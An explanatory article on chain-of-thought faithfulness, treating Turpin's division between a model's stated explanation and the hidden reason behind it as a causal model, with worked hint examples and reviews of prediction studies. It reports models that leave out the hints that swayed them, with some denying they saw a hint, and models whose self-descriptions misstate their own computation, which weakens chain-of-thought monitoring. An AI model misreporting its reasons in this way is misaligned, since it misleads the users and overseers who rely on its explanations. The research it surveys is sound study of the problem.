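# Explain-then-predict reasoning: the stated explanation and the hidden reason behind it

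## What explain-then-predict means and how its reasons divide

In explain-then-predict, a language model first writes an explanation and then gives its answer with that explanation in its context. Many chatbots do this when they show their working before answering a hard question. Writing the explanation first often improves the answer. It also gives readers something to check. In 2022, Tamera Lanham proposed using this for safety by having models think in words and monitoring those words for signs of bad intentions or bad reasoning.

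Monitoring of that kind works only if the words accurately describe how the model reached its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin wrote that the reason for an answer has two parts: the explanation, and whatever caused the model to write it. Monitoring could go wrong because a reader sees only the explanation.

### Why the order matters

A language model continues text. It takes all the text so far, computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats. The model generates its answer this way too, so anything it wrote before the answer is part of the input it computes the answer from.

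*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the following problem as an illustration. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more; how many are left? A model that answers at once gives 27, while one that first writes out the steps gets 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9. The written steps already contain the result, so giving the final answer is close to copying.

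Write x for the question, e for the explanation and y for the answer. Explain-then-predict draws e from p(e | x) and then y from p(y | x, e). The opposite order, predict-then-explain, draws y from p(y | x) and then e from p(e | x, y), so e plays no part in the step that produces the answer. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, make the same point about prompted models: an explanation that comes after the label cannot influence it. (Explanations in the worked examples of the prompt still can, because the model reads those first.)

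### The e-SNLI experiments

Both names come from work that predates the current generation of language models. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations written by crowdworkers to the labels in a standard collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For instance, "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" entails "A man is touching a truck", and the explanation is that leaning over the truck implies touching it.

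Camburu and colleagues had reason to want explanations, because a network can often get the label right by a shortcut. Earlier researchers had found that a network could get 67% of the labels right from the second sentence alone, by picking up on words that tend to go with one label. Camburu and colleagues repeated this and got 66 out of 100 labels right. The shortcut worked far less well for explanations. When they trained a similar network to write explanations from the second sentence alone, fewer than 7 in 100 were correct.

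They then trained networks in both orders. In the predict-then-explain version, a classifier predicted the label and a text generator generated an explanation for it. The explain-then-predict version used two separately trained networks. The first generated an explanation from the sentence pair, and the second predicted a label from that explanation alone.

| Order | Correct labels | Correct explanations (among the first 100 test pairs, where the label was right) |
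|---|---|---|
| Predict-then-explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain-then-predict, simple generator | 81.59% | 49.80% |
| Explain-then-predict, generator with attention over the input words | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Camburu and colleagues concluded that giving up a little accuracy brings more trust that a correct label comes "for the right reasons". Camburu's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), gives the reasoning behind explain-then-predict. In predict-then-explain, the generator has no access to the inner workings of the classifier whose choice it explains, so reversing the order should make an accurate explanation more likely.

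The numbers are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The explanation scores come from only 100 hand-graded test pairs. The team also selected the predict-then-explain network for label accuracy and the explain-then-predict networks for the quality of their text, so some of the improvement is probably due to selection rather than order. And the scores measure whether an explanation correctly justifies the right label, not whether it describes how the network reached that label, a distinction Camburu makes in her thesis.

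The second network saw only the explanation, so the label had to depend on it. But the design doesn't show why the first network wrote that explanation, and this is a further gap, which Turpin's division later identified. Explanations in this dataset usually reveal their label (the second network recovered it from explanations alone 96.83% of the time), so the first network could in principle have chosen a label by some shortcut and written text to match. The network that saw only one sentence wrote poor explanations, which is evidence against this as a general account of the correct ones but doesn't rule it out.

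### Chain of thought

The main form of explain-then-predict today is chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. Wei and colleagues, who introduced the term for the method in the apples example, put a few worked solutions into the prompt, eight for most of their maths tests, and large models imitated the pattern without further training. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts that researchers soon found the instruction "Let's think step by step" was enough, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the technique as standard. Since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, developers have also trained "reasoning models" to work through problems this way.

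Ye and Durrett class chain of thought as explain-then-predict, as do Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness*. Unlike the e-SNLI design, chain of thought uses a single model to write both the explanation and the answer. That model can use the question as well as the explanation when it answers, so the answer need not depend on the explanation.

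The order often does seem to matter. When Wei and colleagues placed the reasoning after the answer, the models did about as well as with no reasoning, so on maths problems the benefit came from having the steps written before the answer. Results on reading tasks were more mixed. Ye and Durrett found that text-davinci-002, the strongest of the four models they tried, did better on all three of their datasets when it explained first (86.9% against 81.1% on a synthetic puzzle, for example). For the weaker models, neither order was consistently better.

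These results concern accuracy. Wei and colleagues were careful about what a chain of thought reveals. They called it "an interpretable window" that suggests how the model *might* have arrived at its answer, and added that fully characterising the underlying computation remained an open question.

### Plausible and faithful

Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for keeping the two strictly apart, because an explanation can have either property without the other. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, makes the same distinction, warning that a readable and persuasive explanation may not match the model's decision process.

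Siegel and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a sentence about an older man sweeping the ground while another person enters a building, and asked whether it follows that the older man is outdoors. The model assigned 99.8% probability to "neutral", meaning that the sentence doesn't settle the matter. When they changed "the building" to "the greyish building", the model assigned 93.8% to "entailment" and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. That explanation is reasonable, but the man was also sweeping the ground in the first version, and the explanation doesn't mention "greyish", the word that changed the answer.

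A reader who saw only the second version could not notice this. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. People who rate explanations, they say, are rating plausibility. In their worst case, a judge relies on a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation for the program's actual reasoning.

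They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation simplifies the process it describes and no method could meet a standard of perfection. Newer results fit this view. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models tried to predict how another model would behave on altered questions, and seeing explanations from the best models corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. But in the same study, one model's choice in a dilemma about pedestrians contradicted its explanation once the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation on that question.

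Siegel and colleagues distinguish whether the answer causally depends on the explanation from whether the explanation describes the decision process. The answer can depend on the explanation only if the explanation comes first, but an explanation in either order may or may not be an accurate description. Explain-then-predict also makes it less clear what describing a decision means, because writing the explanation is part of making the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises this as a general difficulty with asking models to explain themselves, given evidence that the request can change how accurate their predictions are.

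### Turpin's division

Turpin set out his division in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, shortly after he, Julian Michael, Ethan Perez and Sam Bowman released the paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In their experiments, they added cues, called hints, to prompts to push the model towards a chosen answer. In one version, they reordered the multiple-choice options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". On new questions, the models' chains of thought then tended to argue for "(A)" even when it was wrong, and did not mention the pattern. Across the hints they tried, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, averaged over 13 tasks. Those experiments used 2023 models, but *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that later hint experiments found the same kind of omission in reasoning models, some of which wrote that they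 saw no hint.

From this Turpin drew his breakdown. When a model uses chain of thought, or explain-then-predict more generally, the reason for its final answer factors into:

- (A) the explanation;
- (B) "the reason that the model produced the CoT explanation", where CoT is short for chain of thought.

(A) is the stated explanation, written e above, and is the only visible part. (B) is the hidden reason, meaning whatever made the model write this explanation and not another. In the experiment with the reordered options, (A) is an argument for the first option, possibly a good one, and (B) includes the fact that the first option was right in every worked example.

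Every stated explanation has some hidden reason (B) behind it, and (B) can be harmless. In the apples problem, the model presumably wrote "23 − 20 = 3" because the question mentions 23 apples and the use of 20, and a reader can guess that reason. (B) becomes a problem when the reader would not guess it or would object to it.

Turpin saw several reasons to expect such trouble by default. The most basic is that nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for accurately reporting the causes of its behaviour. Training on human ratings may even discourage accurate reporting by favouring explanations that merely look good. Models also learn from explanations written by people, who leave out causes and often explain themselves to persuade. As remedies, he proposed reducing the influence of (B) or moving reasons from (B) into (A).

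Turpin did not claim that the two parts were exhaustive. In a footnote, he added a third factor, the model's prior over the answer choices, which is how much it favors each answer regardless of the explanation. He cited as evidence that models frequently gave final answers that contradicted their own chains of thought, and that in experiments by Leo Gao the answer sometimes barely responded to edits in the explanation that should have changed it. The prior can also strongly influence the answer when the explanation never settles on one option. Turpin guessed that this factor might shrink as models improved, because he expected better models to contradict themselves less.

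He was "fairly uncertain" that this was the right breakdown and asked readers for feedback. The footnote shows one difficulty. Worked examples in which the correct answer is always "(A)" could lead the model to write an argument for "(A)", and could also make it lean towards "(A)" whatever the argument says. The same cause would then belong to both factor (B) and the third factor. Factors (A) and (B) also can't be weighed against each other as separate parts of a reason, because (B) produces (A) and, as Turpin describes it, affects the answer through (A).

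## The division as a causal model, with a worked example

Turpin's footnote is easier to work with as a causal graph. A cause that affects both the explanation and the answer, like the reordered options, has to appear twice in a list of factors but only once in the graph, with two arrows leaving it.

### The graph and its formula

The graph has three variables: the input x, the explanation e and the answer y. Its arrows are

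x → e → y, and x → y.

An arrow means that changing the variable at its tail can change the variable at its head. The input x is the whole prompt, including the question and any hint. The arrow x → y is the direct route, the influence of the input on the answer that does not pass through the explanation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, draw the same graph for chain of thought.

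In an ordinary language model, the question can affect the answer by both routes, because the question is still in the context when the model answers. The model's internal states depend only on the text so far, so it has no separate memory of writing the explanation. Any computation on the question that affects the answer without affecting the explanation therefore belongs to the direct route.

The probability of an answer is then

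p(y | x) = Σ p(e | x) · p(y | x, e), summed over all explanations e.

In *Language Model Cascades*, Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022) give a formula for the probability that a model using chain of thought reaches a particular answer. For each explanation the model could write, the formula multiplies the probability that the model writes it by the probability that the model then gives that answer, and adds up the results. Dohan and colleagues note that nobody can compute this sum in practice because there are too many possible texts. Researchers instead use one very likely explanation, or sample several and take the most common answer.

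The hidden reason is represented in p(e | x), the probability that input x produces explanation e. The explanation's influence on the answer y is how much p(y | x, e) changes when e changes. This second term also includes the direct route from x to y, because it is conditioned on x as well as e. If the input made no difference once the explanation was fixed, the term would reduce to p(y | e) and there would be no direct route. Camburu and colleagues removed the direct route in their explain-then-predict networks by giving the second network only the explanation.

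*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) points out that the left-hand side, p(y | x), is an average over everything the model might write before answering, and that it differs from the probability of the same answer when the model doesn't reason first. So asking a model to answer at once doesn't measure the direct route, because answering without reasoning is a different procedure.

The arrows show which influences the architecture allows, and any of them may be weak or absent on a given question. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) distinguishes four patterns, taking as its input variable the instructions and worked examples around the question:

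- in a causal chain, the input affects the answer only through the chain of thought;
- in a common cause pattern, the input affects both, and the chain of thought has no effect on the answer;
- in full connection, all the arrows are active;
- in isolation, neither the instructions nor the chain of thought affects the answer.

The general case for a language model is full connection, which can reproduce any of the other patterns. In a common cause pattern, the explanation and the answer may always agree even though the explanation has no effect on the answer.

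For reasoning models, *Correlation or Causation* (2025) adds a fourth variable, the long thinking text that comes before a shorter explanation and the answer. If a reader can see the thinking text, it is part of e. If the developer shows only the shorter explanation, the thinking text is part of the hidden reason for that explanation, even though it consists of words.

### Three sources of the hidden reason

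Three things determine which explanation appears on a particular run: features of the input, dispositions in the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), and chance in sampling. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, writes each variable in such a graph as a function of its known causes and of "omitted factors" that account for the remaining variation. In that style,

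e = f(x, θ, u),

where θ stands for the weights and u for the random draws that pick each token.

Hint experiments change features of the input, such as the wording of the question, the order of the options or a user's stated opinion. Some input features, such as the numbers in a maths problem, should shape the explanation.

Dispositions in the weights are tendencies the model brings to every input, such as a preference for a familiar kind of argument. They interact with the input, and the context determines whether they show. For example, a user's opinion changes the explanation only because training left the model responsive to opinions. In *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain of Thought Prompting*, the post that introduced the division, Turpin notes that models learn from authors with incompatible beliefs and so may behave inconsistently from one context to another.

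The remaining source is chance. A model with the same input and the same weights can write different explanations on different runs. Turpin counts this among the less interesting sources of inconsistency, and he thinks one advantage of hints is that they separate it from systematic influence. Chance disappears if the model always picks the most probable token, but the other two sources remain.

*On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (Karimi, Muandet and colleagues, 2023; first appeared in 2022) presents an earlier causal graph, centred on the weights. The paper studies saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier. In this predict-then-explain setting, the image and the training settings (such as how the network's weights were initialised) cause the prediction, and the prediction causes the explanation. Another arrow runs directly from the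 training settings to the explanation. This arrow plays the same role as the direct route in explain-then-predict, with the explanation and the answer swapped.

Karimi and colleagues used 30,000 small image classifiers trained with different settings. They shuffled the predictions and recomputed the explanations to see how far the explanations depended on the predictions. For some explanation methods, the settings directly influenced the explanation much more than they influenced the prediction. In the best-performing models, the prediction had less influence on the explanation than in weaker ones. The researchers called their analysis only an approximation to a full separation of the two paths, and small image classifiers are very different from language models. However, comparing models trained differently can reveal a disposition that operates equally with and without a hint. A hint experiment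 misses such a disposition because adding a hint to one model's prompt leaves its weights fixed, so the disposition has the same effect in both conditions.

### A hint that works entirely through the explanation

Suppose a shop could raise its sales by cutting prices (answer A) or by staying open later (answer B), and its owner asks a model which would work better. The model writes one of two explanations. Explanation e₁ argues that local shoppers compare prices, and e₂ argues that they get home from work too late to visit. After e₁ the model answers A 95% of the time; after e₂ it does so 5% of the time. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative, and e₁ and e₂ stand in for the huge number of texts a real model could write.)

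Without a hint, the model writes e₁ with probability 0.3, so the chance of answer A is

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32.

Now the owner adds a line to the prompt: "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A." Zaman and Srivastava use a hint of this form in their experiments. Suppose it raises the chance of e₁ to 0.8 and changes nothing else. The chance of answer A becomes

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77.

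Neither explanation mentions the professor. The total effect of the hint is 0.77 − 0.32 = 0.45, and the next step is to split it between the two routes.

The standard definitions come from medical statistics and causal inference. James Robins and Sander Greenland defined a "pure" direct effect in 1992, and *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts that Judea Pearl later adopted the definition and renamed it "natural". Pearl illustrates it with sex discrimination in hiring in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001). An applicant's sex may affect an employer's decision directly, or indirectly through qualifications. The direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated their applications as though women had sent them. The indirect effect is the change if employers still treated the men as men, but the men had the same distribution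 of qualifications as women.

Write x₀ for the prompt without the hint and x₁ for the prompt with it. For a language model, the corresponding definitions are:

- **Direct effect:** add the hint, but keep the explanations the model would have written without it. This gives Σ p(e | x₀) · [p(A | x₁, e) − p(A | x₀, e)].
- **Indirect effect:** leave the hint out, but use the explanations the model would have written with it. This gives Σ [p(e | x₁) − p(e | x₀)] · p(A | x₀, e).

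In medicine these quantities are hard to measure, because they require knowing how the same patient would have behaved both with and without treatment. With a language model, an experimenter can run the prompt with the hint, copy the resulting explanation, paste it after the prompt without the hint, and measure the probability of each answer. Zaman and Srivastava do this, and they find that even when an explanation never mentions the hint, the hint often affects the answer partly through that explanation.

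In the shop example, the hint doesn't change the answer once the explanation is fixed, so the direct effect is 0. The indirect effect is

(0.8 − 0.3) × 0.95 + (0.2 − 0.7) × 0.05 = 0.45.

The hint changes the answer only through the explanation, which never mentions the hint. Even if e₁ always led to A and e₂ never did, so that the explanation fully determined the answer, the hint would raise the chance of A from 0.3 to 0.8 without appearing in the text. An explanation can therefore fully determine the answer and still not reveal why the model wrote that explanation. Without the professor's hint, the model would still have written e₁, in the same words, in 3 runs out of 10, which limits what a reader can infer from the text.

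This matters for definitions of faithfulness that rely on the routes. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, treat faithful reasoning as reasoning in which the prompt influences the answer through the chain of thought and not around it. They set three requirements:

- *sufficiency*: the chain of thought leaves little uncertainty about the answer;
- *completeness*: once the chain of thought is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer;
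- *necessity*: changing the chain of thought changes the answer.

The shop example meets all three requirements. Knowing the explanation leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the answer, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. The prompt then adds no further information, and swapping e₁ for e₂ changes the probability of A by 90 percentage points. Jia and colleagues don't claim that meeting these requirements guarantees an honest account. But they also say that a model violates completeness when it uses a hint without mentioning it. That is true if the hint affects the answer directly, but if it only affects which explanation the model writes, the explanation still meets their formal definition of completeness and the reader doesn't learn about the hint.

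It is disputed whether e₁ is unfaithful. It accurately shows the last stage of the process, from argument to answer, but omits the stage before. Zaman and Srivastava would call this incompleteness in the everyday sense, because any short text must leave out much of what a model computes. That is a fair description of e₁, but a shop owner deciding how far to trust the advice would want to know about the professor whether the omission is called incompleteness or unfaithfulness.

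### Opening the direct route

The hint can also act directly on the answer. Suppose it still raises the chance of e₁ from 0.3 to 0.8, but with the hint in the prompt the model answers A 98% of the time after e₁ and 25% of the time after e₂. Then in a quarter of the cases where the model argues for longer opening hours (e₂), it still recommends cutting prices (A).

| | No hint | Hint, direct route closed | Hint, direct route open |
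|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of writing e₁ | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of A after e₁ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Chance of A after e₂ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Overall chance of A | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.834 |

The total effect is now 0.834 − 0.32 = 0.514. The direct effect is 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.149, which averages the hint's direct effect after e₁ and after e₂, weighted by how often the model writes each without the hint. The indirect effect is still 0.45, because it is calculated without the hint in the prompt at the answering stage. The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.149 + 0.45 = 0.599, which is more than the total effect.

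The extra 0.085 comes from the runs that the hint moves from e₂ to e₁. Out of 100 runs, the model would have written e₂ in 70 without the hint. The direct effect comes mostly from these 70 runs, because the hint adds 20 percentage points after e₂ and only 3 after e₁. The indirect effect comes from moving 50 of them to e₁. When both effects occur together, the hint adds only 3 points in those 50 runs, but the direct effect still counts 20. Adding the two effects therefore overcounts by 17 points in 50 runs, or 8.5 answers in 100.

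The overlap arises because the size of the direct push depends on the explanation. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it can also make the total larger than the sum of the direct and indirect effects. Pearl gives an example in which a training programme improves exam results directly and also by getting students to do more homework. The direct effect is 0.32 and the indirect effect is 0.035, but the total is 0.46 because training and homework help more together than they do separately. The two effects are guaranteed to add up to the total only when there is no interaction.

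There are two ways to make them add up, both set out in *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020). Each measures one of the effects in the presence of the other:

- Keep the direct effect at 0.149, and measure the effect of changing the explanations with the hint already in the prompt. This comes to 0.5 × (0.98 − 0.25) = 0.365, and 0.149 + 0.365 = 0.514.
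- Keep the indirect effect at 0.45, and measure the direct push using the explanations the model writes with the hint. This comes to 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.064, and 0.064 + 0.45 = 0.514.

The share of the hint's influence that passes through the explanation can correctly be given as either 71% or 88%, depending on the definition. Preventing the explanation from responding to the hint would reduce the effect by 0.365, or 71%, while the changed explanation alone would produce an effect of 0.45, or 88% of the total. Pearl describes the first as how much of an effect is owed to the intermediate step and the second as how much that step would explain by itself. A claim that most of a hint's influence goes through the text should state which of these it means.

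The two routes can also oppose each other. Pearl cites a contraceptive pill that is suspected of causing blood clots but also prevents pregnancy, which itself causes clots. Similarly, a hint could lead the model to write an argument against the professor's view while also pushing its answer towards that view. The answer might then barely change, and an experimenter who looked only at answers would wrongly conclude that the hint had no influence.

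### The same division inside the explanation

So far e has been a single block, but a model writes it piece by piece. If the explanation consists of sentences s₁, s₂, … sₙ, then

p(e | x) = p(s₁ | x) · p(s₂ | x, s₁) · … · p(sₙ | x, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁).

Dohan and colleagues represent multi-step reasoning this way, with each thought conditioned on the question and all earlier thoughts. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) breaks down a chain of thought similarly. Each sentence therefore depends on the text before it as the answer depends on the whole explanation. The earlier sentences are the visible part of the reason for a new sentence. Whatever made the model write those earlier sentences is hidden, and the input can also affect the new sentence directly. The first sentence has no earlier explanation, so it depends only on the input, the weights and chance.

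In the shop example, suppose the opening sentence is either about prices or about working hours. After an opening about prices, the model goes on to write e₁ 90% of the time, and after one about working hours, 10% of the time. Suppose also that the professor's opinion affects only the opening, raising the chance that it is about prices from 0.25 to 0.875. The chance of e₁ then rises from 0.3 to 0.8, as before:

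- without the hint, 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3;
- with the hint, 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8.

The hint directly affects only the first sentence, which sets what the explanation will discuss and may contain no inference. Someone who checks whether each later sentence follows from the ones before it would correctly find no errors.

A hint could also act a little at every sentence. A route from input to answer can pass through or skip each sentence, so an explanation of ten sentences allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes, counting the one that skips them all. Pearl shows that the effect along a single such route can be impossible to determine from data, even when the graph has no hidden common causes. To isolate the route from the hint through s₁ and then s₂ to the answer, s₁ would need to take its hinted form when it affects s₂ and its unhinted form when it affects the answer directly. Treating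 the explanation as one block avoids this problem but doesn't show where in the text the influence entered.

### Reasons as causes and reasons as justifications

Much of the confusion about explanations comes from the word "reason", which can mean a justification or a cause. A justification counts in favour of an answer, and its quality depends on facts and logic, regardless of who wrote it or why. A cause is something that led to the answer. "Local shoppers compare prices" is a justification for cutting prices, while the professor's opinion is a cause of the model's writing that sentence. The arrows in the graph represent only causes.

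The same thing can be both a justification and a cause. Explanation e₁ justifies answer A and causes it, since swapping e₁ for e₂ changes the model's answer. The professor's opinion might also be a weak justification if she knows something about shops. In Turpin's experiments, the position of the right answers in the worked examples caused the model's answers without justifying them, which is partly why leaving it out of the explanations looked so bad.

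Checking one kind of reason doesn't settle the other. If shoppers do compare prices, the argument in e₁ is just as good after the owner learns that the professor's opinion prompted it. But learning this changes how much the owner should infer from the model's choice of e₁ over e₂, which might have been equally sound.

Showing that e₁ causes answer A also does not establish that the argument in e₁ causes it. An explanation that ends "so the shop should cut its prices" might lead to A because of that last line alone. The factor p(A | x, e₁) would still be 0.95, but the sentences about shoppers would justify the answer without having helped to produce it.

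## What can be inferred from the explanation alone

A reader who has only an explanation and an answer can still assess the explanation as a justification for the answer. For example, the shop owner received the advice to cut prices along with e₁, the argument that local shoppers compare prices. She can check whether the advice follows from the argument, and she can check the facts by asking her customers.

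She can also show the text to another person or model and see whether they reach the same answer, much as Camburu and colleagues' second network predicted labels from explanations alone. If the answers match, the text is enough to lead a reader to the answer, but it may not have led the original model there. When the direct route is open, the model in the shop example sometimes recommends price cuts even after e₂, which would lead any reader to recommend longer opening hours.

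An explanation also implies answers to other questions. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim because "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would then expect the model to say that starfish swim. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right. Counterfactual simulatability is the extent to which an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to changed questions. For open-ended tasks such as summarising, an explanation can only narrow the possible outputs, for example to summaries that mention an opening ceremony.

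### Do explanations help readers predict the model?

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase test. A predictor, either a person or a model, sees a question, the model's answer and a changed question, and guesses how the model will answer the changed one. In the second phase, it guesses again with the explanation in view. The first phase is needed because a predictor can often guess correctly just by working out the right answer. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, go further in some tests, keeping only changed questions on which the predictor and the model disagree about the right answer. They call reasoning "actively helpful" if the predictor is right only when it sees the reasoning, and "actively harmful" if it is right only when it doesn't.

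The most favourable results come from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions described a person by a short list of attributes and asked, for instance, whether the patient had heart disease. The changed question usually differed in one or two attributes. The study measured the share of possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

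gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to about 82%, a gain of 35%. Across all 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, did harm by leaving all five predictors wrong. On moral dilemmas, the average gain was only 6%, and Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions clearly worse.

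To test how much of the gain comes from what the model knows about itself, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family (the families include GPT-5 and Claude 4.5) that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models, and fell less for the other families. So roughly nine tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the original model's reasons. The other tenth may reflect self-knowledge, as the researchers argue, but most of the benefit seems to come from reading any sensible account of why someone would give that answer.

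People gained less from explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The study was small, and the two-point gain in accuracy could be chance, but confidence rose much more than accuracy plausibly could have. Some volunteers abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer. One reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

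Models acting as predictors improved more in the same study, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The predictors could decline to guess, so part of this improvement probably comes from guessing more often. Chains of thought helped them no more than explanations written after the answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the Qwen 3 models' chains of thought were less useful for prediction than the explanations in their final responses. The chains of thought were more than five times as long, which may have made the useful parts harder to find.

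In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanations of its own surprising behaviour help predict when that behaviour will change. An AI agent searched the model's responses, mostly to real user prompts, for surprising behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. Another model then had to predict which edits would change the behaviour. Explanations that the model under study wrote after the fact didn't improve the predictions at all. When the researchers trained models to give better explanations, the new ones helped weak predictors and misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

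Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference from the earlier study may lie in the tasks, which seems right. A model classifying patients may well use the sort of criterion that a sensible explanation would give. When a model does something strange, which is when a reader most needs to know the hidden reason, a sensible explanation is less likely to contain it.

### Two models that write the same text

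A reader, however skilled, cannot always recover the hidden reason from the text, because different hidden reasons can produce identical text. Suppose the shop owner's prompt contains two extra lines, one stating that three other shops on the street sell the same goods and the other that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. Model C writes e₁ whenever the prompt mentions the rival shops, which are part of the question's content. Model H writes e₁ whenever the prompt contains the professor's hint. Otherwise each writes e₂, and both answer A after e₁ and B after e₂. Since this prompt contains both lines, both models write e₁ and answer A, and the reader cannot tell from the text which line led to e₁.

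| Extra lines in the prompt | Model C | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals and professor | e₁, then A | e₁, then A |
| Rivals only | e₁, then A | e₂, then B |
| Professor only | e₂, then B | e₁, then A |
| Neither | e₂, then B | e₂, then B |

When both lines are present, the two models produce the same words. The reader sees only that row, but the hidden reason concerns how the output would change from row to row. Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable because the available data fit more than one value of it. Seeing the whole prompt doesn't help, since both models get the same prompt. A more detailed explanation might not help either. If e₁ cited the three rival shops, model H could still have written it, because the rivals are in the prompt and support the answer the professor favours.

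Readers who know how models generally behave can reasonably use that knowledge to guess the hidden reason. If most models respond to relevant facts and few to professors, then C is the better guess. But this knowledge has to come from experiments or from an understanding of how models are trained, not from the explanation itself.

Prediction tests can separate C from H because they cover other rows of the table, but only if they change the right details. A test that varied the facts about the shop but always left out the professor would never reveal that H follows the hint.

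### Four tempting inferences

Something an explanation leaves out may still have influenced the answer, as the professor's opinion did in the shop example. Karvonen and colleagues found a case that nobody had planted. When Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), it gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. According to the agent's report, the model traced the arithmetic correctly and then stated a range that contradicted it. A careful reader could have noticed the contradiction but would still have had to guess that the names caused it.

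How much a reader can infer from an omission depends on how often the model mentions things that influence it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) cites a rate of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when experimenters put an answer in the prompt as a hint. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hint influenced the model's answer, and that the model never mentions a hint that had no influence. If the model doesn't mention the hint, the probability that it influenced the answer falls to 0.75 / 1.75, or 43%.

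An explanation that mentions a factor doesn't show that the factor influenced the answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to explain its answers, then had it explain its answers to questions in which the user had stated an opinion. Its explanations cited the opinion in 84% of the cases where removing the opinion changed the answer, and in 82% of the cases where removing it made no difference. When a Claude Opus model was given the same exchanges, its explanations cited the user's opinion every time. These explanations came after the answers, but text written before an answer can also mention a hint that has no effect on the answer. Reasoning models often begin by restating the prompt, including the hint, and a model's text can include a motive that has little effect on what the model then does.

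A correct answer is also weak evidence that the model reached it for a sound reason. Model H gives good advice whenever the professor is right. The e-SNLI network that saw only one sentence of each pair still got most labels right. Barez and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers who traced its internal computation found that it partly relied on something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. The answer was right and the method it described is valid, but the description left out the lookup table.

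Incoherence is evidence of unfaithfulness, which makes the remaining inference, from coherence to faithfulness, harder to resist. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates a side of a triangle as 16 and then uses the correct value, 13, without comment. A reader can tell from the text alone that the 13 must have come from something other than the written steps. In the shop example with the direct route open, suppose the owner initially gives a hint a 50% probability. Reading e₂ lowers this to 22%, because a hint makes e₂ less likely. If answer A then follows, contradicting e₂, the probability rises to 59%.

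A coherent text does not give comparable reassurance. According to Barez and colleagues, a reader can detect only one of three kinds of unfaithfulness from the text alone, namely errors that the model corrects without saying so. Detecting the influence of a biased prompt requires experiments on the input, and detecting an unreported shortcut requires access to the model's internals.

### Readers looking for the flaw

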